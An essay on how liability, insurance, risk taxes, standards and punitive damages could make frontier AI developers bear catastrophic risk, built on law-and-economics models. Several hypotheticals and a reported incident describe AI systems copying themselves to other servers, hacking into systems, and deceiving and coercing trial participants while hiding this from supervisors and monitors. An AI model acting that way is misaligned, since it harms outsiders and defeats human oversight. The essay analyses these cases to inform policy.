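# Making AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic risk: liability, insurance, standards, penalties and subsidies

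## Why a company takes too little care against catastrophe

Governments mainly use liability law, compulsory insurance, taxes, safety standards, penalties and subsidies to make companies take account of the dangers they create for other people. Nuclear power, oil drilling, banking and electricity supply all operate under some mix of these tools. Lawyers and economists now debate whether the same tools suit frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The worry is catastrophic risk, a small chance of mass death or of damage in the billions of dollars or more, though the exact threshold varies from law to law.

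An externality is a cost that falls on people who have no part in the activity causing it, and that whoever carries out the activity does not pay. The textbook example is factory smoke that dirties the linen of the laundry next door. The factory owner pays for coal and wages, so he economises on both, but he does not pay for the linen, so he has no reason to reduce the smoke. Internalising the cost means making him bear it, so that he takes it into account in his decisions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reviews the externalities of AI and includes catastrophic risk along with more ordinary ones, such as higher electricity bills for households near data centres. Households can see the higher bills, but catastrophic risk costs nobody anything until a disaster happens. Until then, a company's accounts look much the same whether or not it has taken care.

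In 1920 the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou set out the classic remedy of charging a factory an amount equal to the harm its smoke does. The owner then cuts the smoke wherever that costs less than the charge, and otherwise keeps emitting it. The government has to know the monetary value of the harm, but not how filters work. For a risk, the matching charge is the expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

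Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the two neighbours might settle the matter without any charge. Suppose the smoke costs the laundry $10,000 a year and a filter costs $4,000. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory buys the filter, because that is cheaper than compensating the laundry. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the laundry pays it between $4,000 and $10,000 to fit the filter. The factory fits the filter either way, and the law determines only who pays for it. This works only if both parties know about the harm, can find each other and can hold each other to a contract.

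A company that might cause a catastrophe can't negotiate with its potential victims as it could with a single neighbour. They number in the millions, most have never heard of the risk, and each would do best to let the others pay for the precaution. Steven Shavell's *Liability for accidents* (2008) points out that customers who know a product's dangers pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without the threat of a lawsuit. Bystanders can't exert this pressure because they aren't buying the product. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) classifies catastrophes partly by whether the people who cause them also suffer from them, and places the 2010 BP oil spill among those whose victims had little or no part in causing them.

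### A worked example

A hypothetical firm worth $50 billion runs an operation that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss to other people. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser value the prevention of one expected death at about $9 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to roughly 110,000 deaths.) The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. But the firm can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so it plans around an expected loss of $50 million a year. An engineer proposes a safeguard that would halve the risk and cost $200 million a year.

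| Expected yearly loss | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| To the firm | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The safeguard would cost the firm $200 million. Society would gain $500 million from it, but the firm would gain only $25 million, so the firm does not buy it. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is reckless or wrong about the odds.

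The firm in the example is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) works out the consequences formally. It describes a person with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly as he would treat a $30,000 one. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. A risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *h* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It spends on care until the last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar, at which point that dollar reduces the expected harm to society by *h/y* dollars. For the firm in the example, *h/y* is 20, so it will pass over precautions that would avoid nearly $20 of harm for every dollar spent. Shavell shows that a firm with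 low enough assets will take no care at all.

Limited assets also distort a company's decision whether to take on an activity at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because its own losses stop at $100 million. Similarly, an operation worth a combined $300 million a year to the firm and its customers would not justify $1 billion a year of expected harm, but the firm counts only $50 million of that harm when deciding whether to go ahead.

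Other things equal, a larger firm would take more care. One worth more than $400 billion would buy the safeguard without being made to, because halving a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing that much saves an expected $200 million a year. Whether AI developers are large enough depends on their balance sheets and on how much harm they might do. The example also assumes that the 1-in-1,000 chance is known. Viscusi and Zeckhauser warn that such probabilities are very hard to assess, because rare events leave little experience to learn from and some arise from new technologies.

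Even a firm that could pay for all the harm it caused might take too little care. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley expect companies and nations racing to build advanced AI to cut corners on safety. They add that the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout (2025), who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, gives another reason in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which is that a firm pays for safety research that also benefits its rivals.

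### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

The example assumed that the firm would have to pay, as far as it could, for any disaster it caused, however careful it had been. This rule is called strict liability. Under negligence, the dominant rule, a firm is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

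In the simplest model, strict liability and negligence both lead to the right amount of care. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both care and harm, so it minimises their total cost, which is also the best outcome for society. Under negligence it takes exactly the care the court requires and so escapes liability. But negligence requires the court to know more. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that a court applying strict liability has only to observe the harm, whereas one applying negligence must also work out how much care would have been right and how much the defendant took. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe or evaluate. Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who text at the wheel, counting on the difficulty of proving it. Shavell also names research and development, a more relevant example for a technology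 company, as conduct that would be hard to cover with a negligence standard. A court can check whether a developer installed a known safeguard, but it would have a much harder time deciding how many researchers the developer should have assigned to finding a better one.

Negligence liability also does little to limit how much of a dangerous activity firms undertake. After the firm in the example buys the safeguard, $500 million a year of expected harm remains, and if the safeguard counts as reasonable care, the firm is liable for none of it. Under strict liability, the firm would still have to take some of that harm into account when deciding whether to expand.

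Negligence, however, can give a firm that cannot pay for the full harm a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A court that compared the safeguard's cost of $200 million with the $500 million of harm it prevents would find a firm negligent for omitting it. Buying the safeguard would therefore remove the firm's whole expected liability under negligence, but only half of it under strict liability. A firm worth $300 billion would spend the $200 million under negligence, to avoid $300 million of expected liability, but not under strict liability, where it would avoid only $150 million. The $50 billion firm would refuse under both rules. The choice of rule thus matters a good deal for firms of middling size relative to the harm, but hardly at all for those far too small to pay for it.

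An insurer can pay for losses the firm cannot, but insurance would strengthen the firm's incentive to take care only if the firm bought it and the insurer could verify the firm's precautions. Suppose an insurer offered to cover the full $1 trillion at a fair price of $1 billion a year. Ninety-five per cent of that premium would cover losses the firm would never have borne, so a risk-neutral firm would turn the offer down. If the law forced the firm to buy, an insurer that could verify the safeguard would cut the premium by $500 million, and the firm would spend $200 million on the safeguard to get that reduction. An insurer that could not verify it would charge the same premium with or without it, so the firm would save nothing by adopting it, not even the $25 million it would have saved without insurance. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will bear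 the loss. Shavell contrasts a safety device, which an insurer can inspect cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, observes that compulsory cover can also shut out firms with few assets whose activity would have been worth having.

### Liability or regulation

Unlike liability, safety regulation lets an official enforce a rule before anyone comes to harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two systems based on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

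Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to decide how much care to take, while a regulator who knows less may demand too much or too little. Frontier developers know their own models best, and Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with private employers for AI experts. The developers' advantage would shrink if a public body could test the models itself and pool what it learned across companies.

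Firms' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation or a tax on expected harm to liability, because neither requires a firm to be able to cover the damage from a disaster. A $50 billion firm could never pay $1 trillion in damages, but it could afford a $200 million safeguard that a regulator required, or a tax of $1 billion a year.

Liability is also weaker if victims might not sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source. A pathogen or cyberattack that someone made with the help of an AI model could be hard to trace, and a large enough disaster might leave no working court to sue in. The textbook correction is to raise the damages, so that an injurer with only a one-in-four chance of having to pay would owe four times as much. This has no effect if the original damages already exceed everything the firm owns, because the firm could not pay the extra.

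Liability is mostly cheaper to administer than regulation. Regulators have to inspect every year, whereas courts act only after harm occurs, which in the example happens once in a thousand years on average. When a case does arise, though, the estimates Shavell cites suggest that lawyers, litigants' time and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Shavell concludes that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should also face direct constraints. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation works well enough alone, and that using both is generally best. For frontier AI, Shavell's criteria are evenly divided between favoring liability and favoring regulation, but their relative weight depends on the scale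 of the risk. The larger the possible loss relative to the firm's assets, the smaller the share the firm can be made to pay, so the case for regulating beforehand is strongest for the largest risks.

A tax also acts before harm occurs, but Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that the state must estimate the expected harm to set the tax, while under liability it can wait to see the actual harm. He would use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the suits that victims would not bring.

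### The tools

Liability makes the firm pay for harm after it happens, up to the limit of what it owns. Compulsory insurance makes it buy cover for losses beyond that limit, so it pays for the risk every year through its premium. A risk tax charges the firm for the expected harm it would otherwise not bear, which in the example is $950 million a year without the safeguard and $475 million with it. A resilience standard requires a firm to be able to withstand or contain specified shocks or failures, whether or not this would save the firm money. Penalties, meaning fines and orders to stop, can apply to a firm that breaks a rule even if nobody has yet been harmed. A subsidy pays for part of the precaution, and in the example anything above $175 million a year would make the safeguard worthwhile for the firm. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets stated safety conditions.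 This gives a judgment-proof firm only a modest incentive, because the liability it escapes would cost it at most $50 million a year in the example.

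## How kinds of hazard differ, and which tools fit each

Liability, taxes and the other tools suit some catastrophes better than others. For example, a court can make an oil company pay for a spill, but there is no one to sue for causing a hurricane. Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore classify catastrophes by what causes them, how many people or firms could have prevented them, and whether the people responsible are also the ones who suffer. They argue that each class needs its own mix of tools.

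### Causes and victims

Extreme damage from natural hazards usually has human causes too. Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005 after people had channelled the Mississippi, which removed the delta's protection against storms. The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant put it in an earthquake zone. Other catastrophes, such as Chernobyl in 1986 and the financial crisis of 2008, have almost entirely human causes.

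When people are responsible for a disaster, it matters whether a few of them could have prevented it. BP used several contractors on the well that failed in 2010, but it was in charge, and could have insisted on more careful work and paid for it. Nobody has such control over the billions of people who emit greenhouse gases. Only a few companies made the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, although billions of consumers used sprays containing them, and those companies kept the losses modest by acting together. Viscusi and Zeckhauser hold a small group responsible whenever it could have controlled what a much larger group did.

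The BP spill was an external catastrophe, because it mostly hurt outsiders. In a commons catastrophe, a group harms itself. The name comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay about farmers who share a free pasture and ruin it by grazing too many sheep. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think that farmers in equal positions (a "balanced" commons) would probably solve this problem. They would notice how thin their sheep were and agree on the same limit for everyone, since no farmer could expect to be allowed six sheep while his neighbour had only four.

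Agreement is much harder in an unbalanced commons, where the parties differ in size or history. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine two chemical companies polluting a lake that both depend on. The pollution is raising both companies' costs, and beyond some unknown point it would close both plants. The older, larger company proposes cutting total discharges by 20 per cent and holding them there. The newer, fast-growing company replies that its neighbour caused most of the pollution over several decades. It wants the neighbour to cut by 40 per cent, and would make no cuts itself until its own cumulative discharge had caught up. Both positions are reasonable, so the lake may be close to ruin before the companies agree. China and the United States have had much the same argument over greenhouse gases. Viscusi and Zeckhauser treat climate change as an unbalanced commons, but note that it would count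 as external if one treated today's emitters and the unborn people who will suffer most as separate groups.

They then ask what markets, civil liability and government can each do about three types of risk. Private insurance and self-protection help only up to a point against natural hazards such as hurricanes, because the losses are so large and strike so many people at once. Liability does nothing, because there is no one to deter from causing a storm. Government has the largest role. It can issue warnings, enforce building codes, require or subsidise insurance, and pay for relief.

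Private bargaining rarely works between a company that creates an external risk, such as an oil spill, and its many scattered victims. If the victims understand the danger and have a legal right to stop the activity, they will probably get an injunction instead, because the company could not afford to compensate them for the expected losses. Liability is therefore essential, but it deters only up to the amount the company can pay. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would have government regulate these activities and tax the expected losses above that amount.

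When a group imposes a risk on itself, its members can protect themselves and buy insurance if they have good information. Liability generally doesn't help, though it sometimes can in an unbalanced commons. Regulation and taxes could also work, but unequal parties often block them, as they have with climate change.

### Fat tails and correlated losses

Insurers set premiums largely from past losses. This works for car accidents, but catastrophes have fat tails, meaning that rare extreme events make up much of the expected loss. Past disasters can therefore give little idea of how bad the next will be. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989, the most in American waters until the BP spill released nearly twenty times as much. The worst terrorist attack on American soil before 2001 killed 168 people, and the attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000.

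Viscusi and Zeckhauser show that deaths from earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and hurricanes roughly follow power laws, in which making an event ten times larger always makes it rarer by the same factor. Suppose that losses of at least $1 billion happen once a year on average, losses of at least $10 billion once in ten years, losses of at least $100 billion once a century, and so on. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion then average about $2.3 billion a year, as do losses between $10 billion and $100 billion and losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion. In about one decade in three, no loss reaches $10 billion. An insurer that set its premiums from such a decade would charge for only a third of the expected losses up to $1 trillion.

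Insurance also depends on losses being independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of burning down in any year. About ten will burn each year, costing $3 million, and more than twenty will burn in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose the risk is instead an earthquake, with a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying all 1,000. The expected loss is still $3 million a year, but the insurer needs access to $300 million to be sure of paying. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, premiums must bring in roughly $15 million a year on top of the $3 million.

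Kousky and Cooke (2012) show that an insurer with enough capital to survive fat-tailed or correlated losses may have to charge many times the expected loss, so homeowners who go without disaster insurance may be making a rational choice. *Are Catastrophes Insurable?*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, warns that an insurer selling many similar policies in distant places may believe it has spread its risk, but slight correlations between the weather in those places can add up to a large combined loss. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008 by holding huge numbers of mortgages that were all exposed to a fall in house prices.

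Financial markets have far more money than insurers do, and investors can take on some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay extra interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Liao, Whitlock and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Managing Natural Catastrophic Risks by the Insurance Industry and Government*, find that volatile losses and uncertain models are limiting the cover that private insurers can offer against natural disasters. They describe how governments keep insurance available by widening the pool of people who share the risk and having some of them subsidise others. None of these arrangements would help if an asteroid killed most of humanity, an extreme case for which Viscusi and Zeckhauser call insurance "probably irrelevant".

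### When one firm's safety depends on another's

A firm's precautions may be worth less to it if other firms take none. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) illustrate this in *Interdependent Security* with two airlines deciding whether to screen their passengers' bags for bombs. An explosion would cost an airline 1,000, in any unit of money. An airline that does not screen has a 10 per cent chance of an explosion from a bag it checked in itself. Screening costs 95 and removes that risk. But if the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20 per cent chance of an explosion from a bag transferred from that airline, which the first airline's screening does not prevent. The model counts only one loss per airline, because a second bomb would not make the catastrophe much worse.

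| Expected cost to each airline | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A 95, B 95 | A 295, B 100 |
| A does not screen | A 100, B 295 | A 280, B 280 |

If B screens, A saves 5 by screening too. If B does not, screening leaves A worse off by 15. The benefit of screening falls from 100 to 80, because in a fifth of the cases where A would have caught its own bomb, one from B destroys the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does. They can get stuck with neither screening, which costs them 280 each, when both could be safe for 95 each.

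A tax of just over 15 on any airline that did not screen, or a subsidy of the same size for any that did, would make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline did. Persuading one airline to start might even be enough, because the other would then gain by following. Airlines could also agree to refuse bags from any carrier that does not screen. A single insurer covering both would have a reason to reward each for making the other safer. But if screening cost more than 100, neither airline would screen voluntarily, even if the other did.

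Kunreuther and Heal (2012), in *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, describe how terrorists bombed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 by checking in a bag at Malta, where security was minimal. The airlines then moved it through Frankfurt and London without inspecting it again. Weak security at one point can do more harm in a computer network, because a dangerous bag can destroy one plane, but a hacker who gets into one unprotected computer may reach every other computer on the network. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit to each owner of protecting their own falls towards zero.

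These airlines underinvest even though, in the model, each bears its own loss in full. Companies that can leave losses to outsiders have a further reason to underinvest.

### Customers and outsiders

Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers, which he calls product accidents, from those that hurt anyone else. He also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones costing more than $100 million. A small product accident might be a chatbot giving bad advice that causes minor harm to a consumer who follows it. A large one might be an AI coding agent putting a bug into a customer's widely used technology platform and shutting down systems that depend on it. His example of a large non-product accident is a model still in testing that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

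Companies face some market pressure to prevent product accidents, because customers can buy elsewhere. Trout reviews the economic research and finds that companies tend to take less care when customers cannot judge a product's safety, though a good reputation can partly make up for this. He concludes that liability generally matters less for product accidents, and so insurers have less room to improve safety there. Companies face little market pressure to prevent non-product accidents, such as the one in his testing example, where the company has not begun selling the model that does the damage.

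A large product accident can also hurt third parties. The owner of the technology platform could demand compensation under its contract with the AI developer, or switch to a rival. A hospital that relied on the platform might have no contract with the developer and might not know which model wrote the faulty code. The developer's customers might therefore press it to prevent only part of the harm.

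### Four hazards from AI

A person who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack means to do harm. The developer can probably prevent such misuse at the lowest cost, by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and restricting access to dangerous capabilities. Companies that sell synthetic DNA or run vulnerable computer systems could also block some attacks. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, largely gives up control over how people use the model, so it has to take most precautions before release. Investigators may struggle to trace an attack to one developer, because the attacker could have used several models or found the same information elsewhere. Most attacks would leave survivors to compensate and courts to hear their claims, but the worst engineered pandemic might not. Cyberattacks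 are common enough to provide useful statistics, though attackers change their methods. Biological attacks are much rarer, and those that took place before capable AI models existed are weak evidence of what someone could do with one.

An accident with a deployed system usually has at least two causes, a flaw in the model and the way a customer used it. The developer can often correct the flaw once for everybody, while the customer may be better placed to test the output or keep a backup. Contracts and records will usually identify the developer, and there will normally be survivors to compensate. Small accidents happen often enough to show which uses are dangerous, although each new model makes the older data less relevant. The worst outcomes are harder to predict because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, and a single flaw could hit all of them at once, as falling house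 prices hit the banks' mortgages.

If a developer loses control of a system, the developer is the main cause and usually the only party that could have prevented it cheaply, especially while only the developer has access to the model. Investigators with access to the developer's records could probably trace the system to the developer, though this might be harder if the system had been copied or modified. The harm could range from crimes like those in Trout's example to human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. Smaller incidents can show how control fails, but they may reveal as little about the worst case as the *Exxon Valdez* did about the BP spill. Insurers can never have past cases of human extinction from which to set a premium.

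An extinction would also kill the developer's own staff, which gives them some reason to be careful. But their lives are a tiny fraction of the loss, so this is still mostly an external catastrophe. By Kunreuther and Heal's argument, a developer that expects a careless rival to cause the same disaster gains less from its own precautions and may decide they are not worth the cost.

Diffuse failures come from many systems interacting. For example, trading systems from different companies might react to one another's sales and crash a market, even though each had worked properly in tests. Everyone running such a system contributes, but probably no single user could have prevented the crash. The exchange could perhaps prevent it most cheaply, by limiting trading speed or halting trading. A court would struggle to trace the harm to one developer. Most victims would survive, and many would have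 contributed to the failure themselves, which makes this an unbalanced commons if a few large firms account for most of the activity. Past crashes and blackouts offer some warning, but less once new kinds of systems begin to interact. If nearly all the systems ran on models from a few developers, though, those developers might be able to prevent the failure together, as the makers of chlorofluorocarbons did.

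### Which tools each hazard rules out

Financial tools aimed at the user cannot be relied on to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone planning mass murder will not be deterred by damages he could never pay, and Trout notes that people cannot insure against liability for their own deliberate attacks. The financial pressure therefore has to fall on the developer, which could still buy insurance against claims that it negligently allowed the misuse. Pressure from customers is not much help either, since most victims are not customers and some customers would prefer a model that refuses less.

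Every tool has some use against accidents with deployed systems. Customers can bargain for safety, victims can sue, and insurers can learn from frequent small claims. These methods become unreliable when a flaw in a widely used model causes more damage at once than the developer or its insurer could pay for.

Liability and insurance still have a role if a loss of control causes limited damage. Extinction rules out every tool that depends on someone paying afterwards, including a government backstop (a promise to cover losses beyond what companies and insurers can pay). Compulsory insurance would not help beforehand either, because an insurer would never have to pay for an extinction and so would have no financial reason to charge for the risk or check the precautions against it. A safe harbour would offer developers nothing, because it protects them from lawsuits and nobody could sue after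 an extinction. A risk tax could still make developers pay in advance, but the government would have to estimate the probability of extinction without past cases. Governments could also set safety standards, punish violations before any harm occurred, and subsidise precautions.

Liability that depends on finding one responsible company cannot work for diffuse failures. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's combination of strict liability and a tax, for instance, works best where a single firm controls the dangerous activity. Standards that test each company separately are not enough either, because every company could pass and their systems could still fail together. Governments would need to test how the systems interact, and to set rules or taxes for everyone who connects one. The operators of markets and networks could also refuse to connect systems that lack adequate safeguards, much as airlines could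 refuse unscreened bags.

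## The case for liability: making developers pay for the harm they cause

People harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer in an American court, even if they have never used the model. They would sue under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. State judges have developed it case by case, and it covers new technologies without a new statute. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks reformed tort law should be the main way to govern frontier AI. His critics expect it to be useful mostly until regulation arrives.

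### What a victim must prove

Most claims would be for negligence. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report of a Washington discussion about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), lists four things a victim generally has to prove. The developer must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable precautions. That failure must have caused an injury, and the injury must be of a kind for which courts award damages.

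Duty is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. In their example, researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines could all sue, even though none is a customer.

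To prove breach, the owners would have to show that a reasonable company would have contained the worm better. A court would consider expert opinion and what other developers do. If the company had broken a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, the court might treat that as conclusive proof of breach. But obeying every regulation would not normally be a complete defence.

Causation requires that the worm escaped because of the poor containment and that the damage was not so remote or unforeseeable that blaming the company would be unfair.

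The rules on damages leave out much of the harm a catastrophe would do. American courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so if a computer worm stopped payments for a week without breaking anything, thousands of ruined businesses might have no claim. In most states, damages for a death mainly cover what the survivors have lost, not the value of the victim's life to the victim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) considers changing the rules for deaths, because a company that pays too little for each death will spend too little on preventing them.

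A victim could also sue under product liability law, which lets people claim for injuries from defective products. Some states' versions are close to strict liability and others are close to negligence. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. The researchers thought some states might well decide otherwise for AI.

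### Where a catastrophe claim would struggle

Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help make a biological weapon. The developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. Courts now tend to accept this defence only if the developer could not have foreseen the crime. Frontier developers would find that hard to claim, because they have published warnings about this kind of misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that some courts have protected gun makers from suits over easily foreseeable shootings. AI developers might therefore win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

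Novelty is a bigger problem for liability when no human meant any harm. In another of their examples, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer wanted this, and the developer may say that it could not have predicted it. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, an account of Bloomberg's reporting, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the main federal hacking law is of little help because it requires proof of intent. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable. But the developer's defence that it could not have predicted the harm gets weaker with each incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, developers could no longer plausibly say that nobody expected agents to hack.

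Breach may be the hardest part of a negligence claim to prove. The victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and current law does not count a decision not to build the model as one. A developer that followed the best available advice and still lost control of its model was not negligent. The worst failures could easily be of this kind, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

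Even where a better precaution existed, the company probably holds the evidence for it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls proof of negligence an impossible burden for this reason. Victims can demand documents once they have sued, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies expecting such demands may be less willing to investigate or record dangers.

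Very large claims have a further problem, because judges sometimes limit liability when they consider an enormous or open-ended award unfair.

### Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity

Courts already apply strict liability to the use of explosives and to other uncommon activities that remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil proposes that they do the same for training and deploying advanced AI systems, at least when the developer cannot predict or control how a system will behave. Victims would still have to prove that the system caused their injury, but they would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

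Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains why he prefers liability to a tax for AI but not for climate change. Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. Liability works better for AI because outsiders can hardly tell how much risk a developer's decisions add, but investigators can often trace a disaster to one system. Like Shavell, Weil thinks strict liability gives companies more reason than negligence does to research new safeguards.

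AI fits the rule in some respects. Only a few companies train frontier models, and some of the danger remains however careful they are. But courts also consider an activity's value to society, and they rarely add activities to the list. And they don't usually hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once it has been sold, so a factory that makes explosives usually isn't strictly liable when another firm sets them off. This last obstacle is smaller if an AI developer keeps its model on its own servers than if it publishes the weights. A legislature could remove all these doubts. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute drafted a model bill that would declare frontier AI development ultra-hazardous and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm.

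### Paying for the disaster in advance

Strict liability alone would not make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupted it or left no court to sue in. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in the smaller cases they can handle. If a system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the accident and the risk of catastrophe.

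Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a company worth $50 billion deploys a system with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500,000 from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Under ordinary strict liability, the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so it plans around an expected loss of about $1 million, split equally between the two risks.

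To make the company count the other $100 million, a court would have to collect it when the accident happens. Because the accident happens in only one of every hundred such deployments, the court must charge a hundred times as much, or $10 billion, on top of the $50 million in compensation. The company's expected liability then rises to about $101 million, almost exactly the expected loss to society. The company can pay the award, since $10 billion is a fifth of what it is worth.

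In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from both its human supervisors and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, and so awards each participant an extra $20 million. Weil reasons that the people who deployed the system could not have known it would fail in such a limited way, since they would not have deployed it if they had known it was deceptive.

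This calculation sets the award too low unless the accident was certain to happen. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the company's expected payment would be $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to bring that expected payment up to $2 billion.

Weil admits that existing law is an obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, or something close to it, and most AI accidents would involve no such conduct. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it suggested that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, whereas the ratio in both of these examples is 200 to 1. The Court upheld a ratio of more than 500 to 1 in a 1993 case, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but the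 plaintiff would have suffered that harm. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the lawsuit, which would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might kill.

State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution. A statute that announced the formula in advance would give companies fair warning, which is one of the Court's concerns. Weil also suggests sending part of the money to an AI safety fund, so that plaintiffs would not keep all of a sum largely unrelated to their own injuries.

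### Preventing only the small accidents

Punitive damages could lead a company to prevent the accidents that end in court without reducing catastrophic risk. Weil would therefore allow them only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The clinical trial meets this condition because stopping AI systems from deceiving their supervisors would reduce both. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller probably does not, because better medical data would prevent the mistake but not reduce the larger risk.

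To see why he needs the condition, suppose the company in the illustration can buy one of two precautions. A new training method would halve the chances of both the accident and the catastrophe, while a filter would halve only the chance of the accident.

| Yearly saving in expected loss | To society | To the company, if the award stays at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | about $50 million | about $50 million |
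| Filter | $250,000 | about $50 million |

The figures are based on one such deployment a year. The company would gain as much from the filter as from the training method, so it would buy the cheaper one, which might well be the filter.

A court could correct this if it knew about the filter. The filter makes the accident half as likely, so the right award would be $20 billion, and installing it would save the company almost nothing on punitive damages. But the correction works only if the company can pay the award. If better filters reduced the chance of the accident to 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion. The company could lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected liability for the accident would be $5 million, while the expected loss from the catastrophe would still be $100 million. The filters would also prevent most of the accidents that might have alerted everyone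 else to the system's danger.

Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if companies expect few small accidents, or if the cheapest ways of preventing them do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. The events of 2026 support him on loss of control. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributed this to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Hugging Face could sue, the harm was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and better containment or training might also prevent something much worse.

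Biological misuse is less likely to produce such cases, because a near miss counts in Weil's scheme only if it hurts somebody. If the police arrest a terrorist before he releases a pathogen, nobody has been injured, so nobody can sue.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

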